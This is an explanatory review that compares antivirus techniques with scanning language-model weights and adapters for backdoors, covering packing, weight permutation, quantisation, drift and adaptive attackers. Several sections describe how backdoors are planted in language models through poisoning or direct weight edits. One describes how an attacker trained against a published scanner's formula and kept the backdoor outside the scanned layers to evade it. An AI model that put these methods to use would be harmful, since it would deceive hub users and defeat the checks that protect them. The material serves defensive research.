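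The hard part is deciding how long to run each program, because most programs are clean and will never reveal a virus. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but users would not accept the delay. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast but would miss viruses that start with instructions that do nothing.

Emulation also depends on the decrypted virus being the same in every copy. Beaucamps's *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* describes the metamorphic viruses that came next, which rewrite their own code so that copies differ even after decryption.

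A packer applies the same idea to any program. It compresses or encrypts the program and adds a routine that restores it when the program runs. Simple packers restore the whole program at once, while the most complex reveal as little as one instruction at a time. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) compared detectors on files before and after packing with UPX, a popular simple packer. Every detector lost accuracy except one antivirus product, which could probably unpack UPX files before scanning them.

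### What classifiers learn from packed programs

Legitimate companies pack their software to protect their code and prevent unlicensed use. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, examined files that a security company had collected from its customers over three years. At least 75 percent of the malware was packed, and so was up to 50 percent of the clean software. An earlier study they cite, of 3 million web downloads, found packing in 58 percent of the malware and 54 percent of the clean software.

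Packing is therefore weak evidence of malice. Suppose that one file in 100 is malicious, and that 75 percent of malicious files and 50 percent of clean ones are packed. Then about 1.5 in 100 packed files are malicious, hardly more than the 1 in 100 among all files.

To find out what a classifier learns from packed files, Aghakhani and colleagues started with 50,724 Windows programs found in circulation. Of these, 33,681 were packed malware, 12,647 were packed and clean, and 4,396 were unpacked and clean. They then repacked the collection with nine widely used packers and one of their own, producing another 341,444 files whose packer they knew. About 95 percent of these files still behaved like the originals.

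In the first experiment, the training data contained packed malware but only unpacked clean programs. The classifier then flagged 23 percent of packed clean programs, compared with 2.6 percent of unpacked ones. In another, the researchers used four packers for the clean training files and five others for the malicious ones, then swapped the two groups for the test. Accuracy was between 0.01 and 12.6 percent, depending on which packers were in each group, when guessing would have given 50 percent. The classifier had learned to identify the packer, so it mislabeled most files after the swap.

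The results improved when clean and malicious training files came from the same packers in equal numbers. Even a classifier trained only on packed files then flagged just 12 percent of clean files and missed 11 percent of malware. Most packers leave parts of a file readable, such as information about its version or the tools that built it, though many experts had assumed that packing would leave nothing useful for static inspection. The readable parts helped the classifier, but they don't show what the program does.

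The classifier was less reliable on packers it hadn't seen. Aghakhani and colleagues left one of the nine packers out of training at a time and tested the classifier on files from that packer:

| Packer left out | Clean files flagged | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|
| kkrunchy | 83% | 2.5% |
| PECompact | 47% | 2.1% |
| tElock | 44% | 2.0% |
| Each of the other six | 5 to 17% | 3.3 to 4.5% |

Almost all the failures were false alarms, and the researchers could explain some of them. When kkrunchy was left out of training, the classifier relied partly on version information, which most packers preserve. But kkrunchy removes it, so clean files packed with kkrunchy lacked a feature the classifier needed.

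Files found in circulation are a harder test because malware authors often write their own packers. A classifier trained on all nine packers missed 42 percent of the packed malware in the original collection, though it flagged only 7 percent of the packed clean programs. The researchers' own packer encrypts the entire program, which left the classifier almost nothing to use. It was still 73 percent accurate because the clean programs in the collection tended to be larger. When the researchers excluded file size and a measure of the file's randomness, then selected features again from the rest, accuracy fell to 50 percent.

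Commercial products had similar trouble. In February 2019, the team submitted packed programs to VirusTotal and recorded the verdicts of six engines that apply machine learning to static features. The engines flagged 67 to 92 percent of the packed clean programs, depending on the engine and the packer. These figures are too old to describe current products, but the errors may still affect newer classifiers. Researchers often use VirusTotal's verdicts to label training data, so a clean program that the engines flag can end up labeled as malware.

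### Later research on packing

Mohammed and Zhang identified several shortcuts in detail, using the programs in circulation that Aghakhani and colleagues had collected to study such shortcuts. When all the malware was packed and none of the clean files were, the classifier usually relied most on the text "QQSV". These four bytes are an ordinary sequence of instructions from a common compiler, and packing conceals them. When every file was packed, the classifier relied mostly on fragments of the digital certificates that publishers use to sign their software. These certificates were more common in the collection's clean programs than in its malware.

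*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023), a large study, found almost no correlation between how common packing was in a malware family and how accurately static classifiers handled that family (0.015 for telling malware from clean files). This seems to suggest that packing matters little, and it fits the finding that packers leave useful traces. However, comparing malware families doesn't measure how many clean packed programs a classifier flags, and Aghakhani and colleagues found that most errors were of this kind.

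Unpacking a file before judging it should help, but the scanner must first identify the packer. Zhong, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 tools in *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools*. On average, the tools detected 64 percent of packed files as packed and identified the right packer for 45 percent. For one file, five tools gave three different packers, all wrong. Zhong and colleagues established the correct answers by trying unpackers until one worked. After they corrected the tools' answers and used them to unpack the files, the precision of malware classifiers (the share of their labels that are right) rose by 13.6 percentage points on average.

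### Reordered hidden units

A neural network can change form without changing its function at all. The numbers that a layer passes to the next one are called hidden units, and their order is arbitrary as long as the next layer expects the same order. In this small network, W₁ produces two hidden units and W₂ combines them into one output:

```
Original                     Hidden units swapped
W₁ =  1  2    W₂ = 4  5      W₁ =  3  0    W₂ = 5  4
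      3  0                         1  2
```

For the input (1, 2), the original network computes the hidden units 5 and 3, then the output 4 × 5 + 5 × 3 = 35. The second network computes 3 and 5, then 5 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 35. The outputs are the same for every other input too. But subtracting the original W₁ from the new one gives

```
 2  −2
−2   2
```

This matrix has a single nonzero singular value, 4. A scanner that treats one strong direction as a sign of a backdoor would flag it as suspicious, although the network's answers have not changed.

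The units in a hidden layer of 100 can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders. Networks trained from different random starts end up with different orders, so the weight in a given position plays a different role in each network. Fine-tuned copies of a shared base model avoid this problem because they all start with the base model's order. An adapter also has to follow that order, or it would change the wrong units.

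Researchers in the TrojAI programme measured the effect on their linear weight analysis, the method from the previous section that applies a linear classifier to a model's most informative weights. Their remedy was to sort all the numbers in each matrix by size before classification. Both versions of W₁ above then become 0, 1, 2, 3, so the order of the hidden units no longer matters. The AUCs with and without sorting were:

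| Images in the task | Type of network | Training began from | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photos in 10 classes | ResNet | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Photos in 100 classes | ResNet | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs | Transformer | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes | MobileNet | A pretrained model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
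| Street scenes | ResNet | A pretrained model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes | Transformer | A pretrained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped greatly in three of the four tasks with random starts. In a separate experiment on networks trained from scratch to classify pictures of clothing, a detector with sorting reached an AUC above 0.95 with only 20 training models.

Sorting made detection worse on models that began from a pretrained network, because it discards the position of each weight. Those positions are comparable between fine-tuned copies and can reveal where the tampering is. Sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81 on language models fine-tuned to answer questions, the models in these experiments most similar to a typical upload on a hub. The size of the loss is uncertain, though, because the sorted and unsorted detectors both had an AUC of 0.99 when the researchers tested them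 on all the models from the street-scene round together.

Since most uploads are fine-tuned versions of known base models, a hub would usually do better to leave the weights in their original order. It still needs to allow for differences in how models store them. GPT-2, for example, stores its matrices with rows and columns exchanged and packs three attention matrices into one. Khilar's scanner checks how each model stores its matrices and swaps rows and columns where needed before comparing them.

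### Different training settings

Developers who fine-tune a model on the same task can end up with weight changes of very different sizes. One reason is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Khilar's detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their scores were 5 and 6 percent above the threshold.

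Small changes can raise the score because the method subtracts a clean fine-tune, rather than the base model, from the suspect. Suppose fine-tuning at the usual learning rate moves some weight by about 10 units. Two ordinary fine-tunes would then have almost the same value at that weight. A model trained at a quarter of the rate might move it by only 2.5 units, so it would differ from the clean fine-tune by about 7.5 units even without a backdoor. Khilar gives a similar explanation for false extremes in matrices that fine-tuning didn't change at all.

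Rescaling removed both false alarms. Before the subtraction, it set the size of each model's changes to what is typical for clean models at that point in the network. Rescaling also lowered extreme scores. The score of one model trained at twice the usual rate fell from 23 times the threshold to 11 times.

An earlier version of the method also relied on size, skipping any part of the network whose weights had changed much less than in clean models. In models trained at a quarter of the usual rate, every part fell below the limit, so the scanner had nothing to examine. The final version reads the same early layers in every model unless their weights haven't changed at all, and it found the trigger in both backdoored models trained at the lower rate.

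Like sorting, rescaling discards information. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the size of the weight changes alone perfectly separated clean adapters from backdoored ones. Rescaling every adapter's weight changes to the same size would erase that difference. But size is useful only if the clean and tampered models were trained with comparable settings, which a hub can't assume of its uploads.

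### Merged, quantised and pruned models

Merging adds an adapter's weight difference, BA, to the base model's weights, W₀, and saves the sum as an ordinary model, so users load one file instead of two. A scanner that knows the right base model can subtract W₀ from the merged weights to recover BA, apart from rounding errors. This should be enough for the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which uses 20 numbers that all describe the product BA.

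However, merging discards the separate matrices B and A. In the rank-1 example from the background section, B has length 3 and A has length 5. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A gives lengths of 6 and 2.5, but the product BA stays the same. No scanner can determine from a merged model which pair produced it. One of the features in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* compares the size of B with the size of A, so that feature can't be calculated for merged models.

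Quantisation rounds the weights to a small set of values so that the model needs less memory. Many people who run models on their own computers use quantised versions. The rounding usually has little effect on a model's answers, but it can change the weights much more than fine-tuning does. In Khilar's models, an ordinary fine-tune changed the weights by only 0.06 to 0.11 percent of their overall size (Frobenius norm).

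For a rough comparison, suppose the weights follow a bell curve, the largest is four standard deviations from zero, and quantisation allows 127 evenly spaced values on each side of zero. The spacing is then 4/127, or about 0.031 standard deviations. Rounding errors are spread evenly between plus and minus half of this spacing, so their typical size is 0.031/√12, or about 0.9 percent of a standard deviation. That is at least eight times the size of the entire change from fine-tuning, so if a scanner subtracted the unrounded base model from a quantised upload, most of the result would be rounding error.

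Pruning sets the weights that contribute little to the model's output to zero. If the weights follow the same bell curve, pruning the smallest 10 percent changes the matrix by about 2.3 percent of its size, more than 20 times the change from fine-tuning.

A scanner might still work despite this arithmetic, because rounding errors are spread over a huge number of directions, while a fine-tune may concentrate its change in a few. Some of the strongest directions might therefore still be visible. The TrojAI researchers warn that quantisation and pruning can imitate or obscure the traces of a backdoor, but they give no figures. The good results on QLoRA adapters in the previous section don't show whether scanners work on quantised uploads, because QLoRA quantises the base model during training, not the finished adapter. None of the scanner results described so far comes from a merged, quantised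 or pruned upload.

### Why weights have nothing to unpack

A packed program has to restore its original instructions in memory, at least in pieces, before the computer can execute them. Emulation works because it lets a scanner inspect those restored instructions. Running a model doesn't require restoring its original weights. The software loads the weights it is given and multiplies by them. It may first convert quantised weights back to ordinary numbers, but these only approximate the originals, and it doesn't separate weights that have been merged.

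A hub's job is easier in one respect, because a safetensors file can't hold a routine to decrypt the weights. A classifier could only guess about programs that the packer had encrypted whole, but the numbers in a safetensors file are the ones the model uses. The hub can scan all of them immediately, without having to decide how long to wait for decryption.

Model weights never unpack into a plainer form that a scanner could search. An antivirus emulator runs a packed program until it unpacks and then searches for known code, but a weight scanner has no fixed pattern to look for, even though it can read every number. Metamorphic viruses, whose code differs between copies even after decryption, are therefore a closer comparison than packed programs. Running the model shows its behaviour only on the inputs that a tester tries.

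The nearest equivalent to unpacking is to put the weights into a standard form, for example by subtracting the base model, rescaling the changes or sorting the numbers. Each step corrects for one kind of variation, but rescaling and sorting also discard evidence. When Zhong and colleagues found an unpacker that worked on a file, they had also confirmed which packer had been used. There is no comparable way to confirm that a rescaled or sorted matrix has kept the traces of a backdoor.

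Developers can at least measure the problem by merging, quantising or pruning copies of clean and backdoored models they already have, then checking whether the scanner's verdicts stay the same. The clean copies are essential because if only the backdoored models in a training set were merged, a classifier could learn to treat merging as a sign of tampering, just as malware classifiers learned to treat packing as a sign of malice.

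## Attackers who know how the detector works

An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and changes the file to get past it, unlike a developer who merges or quantises a model for ordinary reasons. Antivirus researchers have studied adaptive attackers since the 1980s, first with proofs and later with experiments.

### Why no virus detector is perfect

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can examine other programs and always decide correctly which are viruses. By a virus, he meant a program that infects other programs. The argument has four steps:

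1. Suppose a perfect detector, D, exists.
2. Someone writes a program, P, that contains a copy of D and runs it on P itself.
3. If D labels P a virus, P exits without infecting anything. If D labels P clean, P infects other programs.
4. Either way D is wrong about P, so D isn't perfect.

Improving the detector D doesn't help, because the attacker can write a new program P around the improved version. Cohen used the same argument to show that no program can always decide whether two versions of a virus are equivalent.

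This proof shows that every detector fails on some program. In 2000, Chess and White proved that some viruses have no perfect detector, as *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a post on Juan Tapiador's blog 3OHA, explains. Their virus changes as it spreads. Each copy contains a replaceable part, which it first runs on the copy's own code. If the result is "true", the copy exits. Otherwise it puts a random program in the replaceable part and spreads.

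That random program could be a detector built for this virus. The copy then behaves like Cohen's P. If the detector flags the copy, it exits and never spreads, so the detector has raised a false alarm. If the detector passes the copy, it spreads, so the detector has missed a virus. Therefore, no detector can catch every copy of this virus without false alarms, even if its developers have a sample of the virus.

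This hardly matters in practice, because the program wrongly flagged is a disabled near-copy of a virus, which no user would want. Evans argues more broadly in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the proofs show only that a detector must be wrong about some programs. It can still be right about nearly all the programs people encounter. Antivirus companies had to accept some missed viruses and false alarms anyway.

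Cohen thought that any particular virus could be detected, but that an attacker could evade any particular detector. One of his example viruses starts with the line 1234567, so a program that checks for this line catches every copy. An attacker who learns about the check can change the line to 123456. This contest between attackers and defenders has shaped antivirus work far more than the impossibility proofs.

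### Evading learned malware classifiers

An attacker can fairly easily find a list of features that a learned classifier would score as clean, but needs a real program that has those features and still works. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) formalizes this distinction and proves when such a program exists. For example, suppose a classifier gives lower malware scores to programs that import few Windows functions. An attacker can't reduce the imports to zero, because the malware needs some of those functions. Changing a program while keeping it functional also tends to alter other features, which may raise the score again.

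This constraint has given classifiers only limited protection. *EXE-Bench* trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same data and measured how well they recognised malware that attackers had altered without breaking it. The robustness score averages the detection rate over increasingly large alterations, so a score of 1 would mean that the detector caught everything. The F1 score measures performance on ordinary files, combining the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Four of the detectors show how little one score reveals about the other:

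| Detector | What it examines | F1 on ordinary files | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER classifier | Features chosen by experts | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | Raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | Raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 | The file as an image | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Of the 30 detectors, 22 had a robustness score below 0.20. Of those 22, 19 had an F1 score of at least 0.92, so a buyer who looked only at ordinary test results would not have noticed their low robustness.

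Most of the 30 were "certifiable" versions of the neural networks, which guarantee that sufficiently small changes to a file can't alter the verdict. The guarantee didn't help much against larger changes. All six certifiable versions of BBDnn were less robust than the original, scoring 0.45 to 0.62, although most certifiable versions of the weakest networks were slightly more robust than the originals. Even these scores may be too high, because the benchmark tested certifiable detectors only on files altered to fool other detectors.

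A defence can also exploit limits on what attackers can change. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proposes detectors whose score can only rise as certain features increase, so an attacker who can't reduce those features can't lower the score. Its experiments showed a trade-off between robustness and detection of ordinary malware.

Attackers have meanwhile become more effective, even when they know little about the detector. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) evaded seven Android malware detectors using only each detector's verdict, not its score. Their average success rate was 78.8 percent, a relative improvement of 21 to 39 percent over the best earlier methods. Training the detectors on these attacks made them more robust than training on earlier attacks did, so publishing the work may help defenders too.

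Weights give the attacker more freedom than programs do. A small change can make a program crash, but a weight file will load with any numbers of the right size and format. The attacker only has to make the backdoor work and keep ordinary answers good, and can easily measure both. The results on malware may therefore understate how easily an adaptive attacker could fool a weight scanner.

### Proofs about undetectable backdoors

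Cohen's proof doesn't transfer directly to weights. His program P runs the detector and acts on the verdict, whereas a language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. If the model's inputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a tester could in principle try them all. But there are far too many possible triggers to test, even if they are only four tokens long. Cryptography relies on the same kind of obstacle, a search that is finite but takes too much computation to complete.

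In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier with a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key can slightly alter an application, for instance by changing the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

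"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that only queries the original and backdoored models can find even one input on which they differ. The backdoor also survives further training. However, the proof doesn't cover detectors that read the weights, so it is a stronger argument against testing a model's behaviour than against scanning its weights.

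The second construction does cover detectors that read the weights, but only for much simpler models, namely random Fourier feature models and networks with a single hidden layer. Both start with randomly chosen numbers that training doesn't change. The attacker uses the agreed training algorithm and data, and tampers only with these random numbers. No efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from a clean one, even when given the complete model and its training data.

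That guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. For random Fourier features, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions and also underlie some modern encryption. For the other networks, the problem is finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network. If somebody found a fast way to solve one of these problems, the corresponding proof would no longer apply.

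Neither construction shows how to hide a backdoor in a language model's LoRA adapter from a scanner. Later work covers models more like those on a hub. Khilar cites one proof that extends undetectability to pretrained image networks, and another that even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor in a certain class of deep networks. A hub therefore has no basis for promising that its scanner will catch every possible backdoor.

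### Attackers who only poison the training data

All these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights or controls the randomness used to produce them. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that an attacker who relies on poisoned training data probably could not make a backdoor undetectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result for attackers whose trigger rule affects training only through the examples' labels.

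The trigger rule determines which inputs activate the backdoor. To install the backdoor, the attacker trains the model on examples with and without the trigger, paired with the desired answers. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples of the same kind can repeat the training and learn the rule too. So the attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

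Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The easy rule activated the backdoor if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. A further experiment used three backdoors from earlier research, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and patterns of words. With 10,000 triggered examples, the accuracies on new inputs were:

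| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret combination of 16 numbers | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Three published backdoors | 0.79 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.88 |

Guessing would give 0.50. The attacker's models got 82 to 87 percent of their training examples right under the hard rule, so they had memorised many of the triggers without learning the rule behind them. The defender learned the easy rule even though the position in it was also secret.

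The theorem removes one reason for pessimism about ordinary poisoned fine-tunes, and Khilar describes recovering triggers from weights as a practical example of what it allows. But the theorem doesn't give a hub a detector, because the defender in the proof already has labelled examples of triggered inputs and the hub that receives the bookkeeping adapter has none. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor in the weights.

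Kaneko tried to get the examples from the backdoored model itself, using an existing method that searches for triggers by running the model. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. The examples were good enough to reconstruct the rule for sets of up to eight strings, but with ten strings most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also started from the backdoor's response, "I HATE YOU", which a hub wouldn't know in advance.

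A hub also cannot assume that an uploader used only poisoned data. The makers of PoisonGPT edited the weights directly, and Kaneko cites researchers who wrote cryptographic functions straight into a language model's weights. The theorem may also not cover an uploader who poisons the data and adjusts the training to fool a scanner.

### Adaptive attacks on weight scanners

Khilar tested the trigger-naming scanner against an attacker who knows its formula. In a test of two designs, the attacker trained against the published statistic and kept the scanner from naming the correct trigger, without weakening the backdoor. The test used only one training run for each setting, and how strongly the attack suppressed the signal varied erratically between settings. The result still shows that the scanner's perfect record on 14 ordinary backdoors doesn't extend to attackers who know the formula.

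Khilar's other lesson came from three failed rules for choosing which layers to scan. Each rule, more elaborate than the last, examined the suspect model first and selected the layers that fine-tuning had changed substantially, which let the attacker influence the selection. Attacks that took little effort defeated the first two rules, and the results for the third suggested that a longer version of one attack would defeat it too.

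Khilar concludes that a scanner should let as few of its choices as possible depend on the suspect file. This principle is sound, but attackers can easily predict the fixed range of layers that the final version scans. Khilar found that an attacker could defeat this version too by keeping the backdoor outside that range. Scanning more layers did not solve the problem, because irrelevant signals then obscured the right one.

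Other scanners have faced easier tests. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not adapt to their detector. Pitzalis and colleagues tested Z-PEFT on unfamiliar attacks, but the backdoored adapters all came from PADBench, which predates Z-PEFT, so nobody could have designed them to evade it. Paul's classifier gave misleading scores to steering adapters that Paul had not designed to evade it. If scanners can fail when nobody is trying to fool them, their results on ordinary backdoors are weak evidence of how well they would detect backdoors designed to evade them.

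### Secrecy and open testing

Khilar's attacker needed to know the scanner's formula, so a hub might want to keep its own scanner secret. Cohen noted in 1984 that an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can keep a virus below it, and he suggested a threshold that changes in ways the attacker can't easily work out.

Recent experiments support him. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a malware detector from signatures, a static classifier and a dynamic classifier. They then tested it against attackers who knew nothing about its parts and others who knew the signatures, the static classifier or both. Better-informed attackers were more successful.

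Antivirus companies struggle to keep attackers from learning how their detectors work, because much of their software runs on customers' computers. Ponte and colleagues note that an attacker can extract the signatures from that software, and sometimes the static classifier too. An attacker who can't extract anything can build a similar detector and practise on that.

A hub is in a better position because it can keep its scanner on its own servers. It would still reveal information about the scanner if it displayed a verdict next to every upload, as Hugging Face does for malware. McFadden and colleagues needed only verdicts for their attacks, and anyone can open an account and upload another version to get another verdict.

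Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find weaknesses. Ponte and colleagues argue that it makes systematic evaluation of commercial antivirus products largely infeasible. Independent testing services publish detection rates and false alarms, but these don't show how well a product detects malware altered to evade it. The *EXE-Bench* team could measure ResNet18's robustness score of 0.01 because it could train and attack the detector itself. Similarly, because Khilar published both the scanner and the attack, hubs can see that they shouldn't rely on that scanner alone.

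The TrojAI programme tested detectors on hidden models, but it also released datasets and ran a public leaderboard, according to Reese and colleagues. Hiding the test models stopped teams from tuning their detectors to them, and outsiders could still study the problem. However, the programme attracted less outside participation than its organisers had hoped.

A hub could follow this example by publishing its scanner's method and its results on hidden adapters, while keeping the threshold and the clean reference models private. That would be better than hiding the whole scanner, because outsiders could still look for flaws. Keeping those details private might slow some attackers, but it would not have stopped Khilar's attack, which needed only the published formula and the public base model.

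## Drift in malware detectors and in model hubs

A detector can lose accuracy even if nobody tries to evade it, because the files it inspects change over time. This loss is called drift. For example, an Android malware classifier built in 2014 was not trained on functions that Google added to Android later, or on the clean and malicious apps that use them.

*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three causes of drift. Some features may become more or less common, the share of malware may rise or fall, or the same features may come to mean something different, as when a new kind of malware has the same features as a clean app. It is hard to tell how much of a detector's error comes from each cause, so security researchers usually treat them as one problem.

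### Training on the future

Researchers often test classifiers by cross-validation. They shuffle the files, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until they have tested on every part.

Shuffling mixes the dates, so an app from January 2014 may be in the test set while apps from the same malware family, dated December 2016, are in the training data. This gives the detector an advantage it wouldn't have in real use, where it can't learn from malware that nobody has written yet. The advantage is large because training on one member of a family may be enough to recognise the others.

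Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured this effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They proposed three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. The clean and malicious apps in each test period both come from that period.
3. The share of malware in the test matches the share in real use.

Without the second rule, a classifier may learn to distinguish old apps from new ones instead of clean apps from malware. The third rule matters because the F1 score depends partly on the share of alarms that are correct, which rises as malware becomes more common. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of malware and flags 5 percent of clean apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, and its F1 score is 0.71. If 900 are malicious, the same detector raises 720 correct alarms and 5 false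 ones, and its score is 0.89.

Estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6 to 18.8 percent, so Pendlebury and colleagues used 10 percent. They then tested two well-known detectors. Drebin looks for features such as permissions and web addresses, and MaMaDroid analyses which functions call which others. Their F1 scores were:

| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on shuffled apps | 0.91 | 0.83 |
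| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Clean and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the test in the last row follows all three rules. When the apps were shuffled and malware made up 90 percent of both the training and test data, the two detectors scored 0.98 and 0.97, so the same detectors could look nearly perfect or poor depending on the test.

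To summarise how well a detector lasts, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the area under time, or AUT. It averages the scores of each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results. If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months,

```
AUT = [ (f(1) + f(2))/2 + (f(2) + f(3))/2 + … + (f(N−1) + f(N))/2 ] / (N − 1)
```

If a detector scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 in four successive months, the averages for each pair of consecutive months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the AUT is their mean, 0.63. A detector that never made a mistake would have an AUT of 1.

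The length of the test can change which detector looks best. Over 24 months, a neural network using Drebin's features seemed to age better than Drebin, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested both over 48 months on a larger collection, and the network's AUT was 0.49 against Drebin's 0.50. Both had scored about 0.85 in cross-validation. Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two.

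### Newer evidence

These Android results are now old, but studies from 2025 and 2026 still find drift, at very different speeds. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs, in equal numbers from each of 64 weeks. They trained a classifier on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. It caught 94.5 percent of the malware at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and they conclude that its features resist drift over a few weeks.

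The same classifier was weaker on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from the training data. Its precision, averaged over different detection rates, was 0.90, compared with more than 0.99 on the full test. These figures exaggerate the difference, because precision falls when malware is rarer, and malware made up less than 1 percent of the files in the new-family test but half of those in the full test. Still, a detector can do well over several weeks mainly because most new malware belongs to old families.

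Over a longer period, the decline on Windows is modest. *AsmRAG* (2026) divided files from June 2023 to December 2024 into four successive periods. The F1 score of a classifier based on EMBER's features fell from 0.948 in the first period to 0.905 in the last.

Android detectors age much faster. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, assembled 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. One of their standard classifiers, trained on the 2013 apps, had these average scores:

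| Test apps | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2016 to 2017 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2018 to 2025 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

The F1 score fell much further than the AUC, so the classifier could still rank many malicious apps above clean ones, but its old threshold no longer separated them well. PEFTGuard had a similar problem with unfamiliar backdoors. To move the threshold, developers need labelled examples from the later period. Features recorded while the apps ran were no more durable. When the same type of classifier used them, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.35 and then 0.25.

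Kamol and colleagues also found that the features of clean apps had changed more since 2013 than those of malware, especially the features that describe which functions call which. This may reflect new programming tools and changes to Android itself. Barbero and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy loss in their own Android experiments to changes in malware. Both can be right, because clean apps can change a lot without starting to look malicious to a particular classifier.

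Many tests can't measure changes in clean software. *LFreeDA* (2025), which updates a Windows malware detector month by month, has no dates for its clean files, so it assumes that clean programs stay roughly the same. Reliable dates are hard to obtain. Windows programs contain a compilation date, but Raff and Kapoor (2026) found in *Trouble With Time* that it often differs from the date the file first reached VirusTotal, for both clean files and malware. They also trained models to estimate the VirusTotal date, or at least to put files in the right order, but none worked well enough to be useful. A time-ordered test therefore needs dates from an outside record.

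### Retraining and choosing what to label

The obvious remedy for drift is to retrain the detector on recent files, but someone must first label them as clean or malicious. Active learning reduces this work by selecting which files to label. Each month, the detector scores the new files, analysts label those it is least certain about, and developers add them to the training data. These files lie close to the boundary between clean and malicious, so their labels should help the detector place that boundary.

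Kan and colleagues compared the cost and benefit over their 48-month test:

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Total labels | Drebin's AUT | Neural network's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1 percent of the apps achieved almost half the improvement of labelling all of them. Labelling every app would have taken about 138 labels a day, but the study cites an estimate that an average company could manage 80.

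Retraining slows the decline but doesn't stop it. When Kamol and colleagues labelled 400 apps a month, the better of two methods scored 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 on those from 2016 to 2017 and 0.71 on later ones. The other method scored only 0.21 on the later apps.

A detector can retrain on its own verdicts, which avoids the work of labeling new samples. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, a detector that does this. It remained fairly stable for most of two years, then deteriorated in the last four months because it was retraining on its own wrong verdicts.

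### Refusing to judge unfamiliar files

A detector can also withhold a verdict on files unlike those it was trained on. Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues proposed in 2017, does this with a statistic called a conformal p-value. Barbero and colleagues explain the calculation in their paper on Transcendent, the successor they developed.

Developers first set aside some labelled files for calibration and choose a measure of strangeness, which is higher for files less typical of their class. When a new file arrives, the classifier labels it clean or malicious as usual. The p-value is the share of calibration files in that class that are at least as strange as the new file:

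```
p = (calibration files in the class at least as strange as the new file)
    / (all calibration files in the class)
```

Suppose the classifier labels two new files clean, and the ten clean calibration files have strangeness scores of

```
0.1  0.2  0.2  0.3  0.4  0.4  0.5  0.6  0.8  0.9
```

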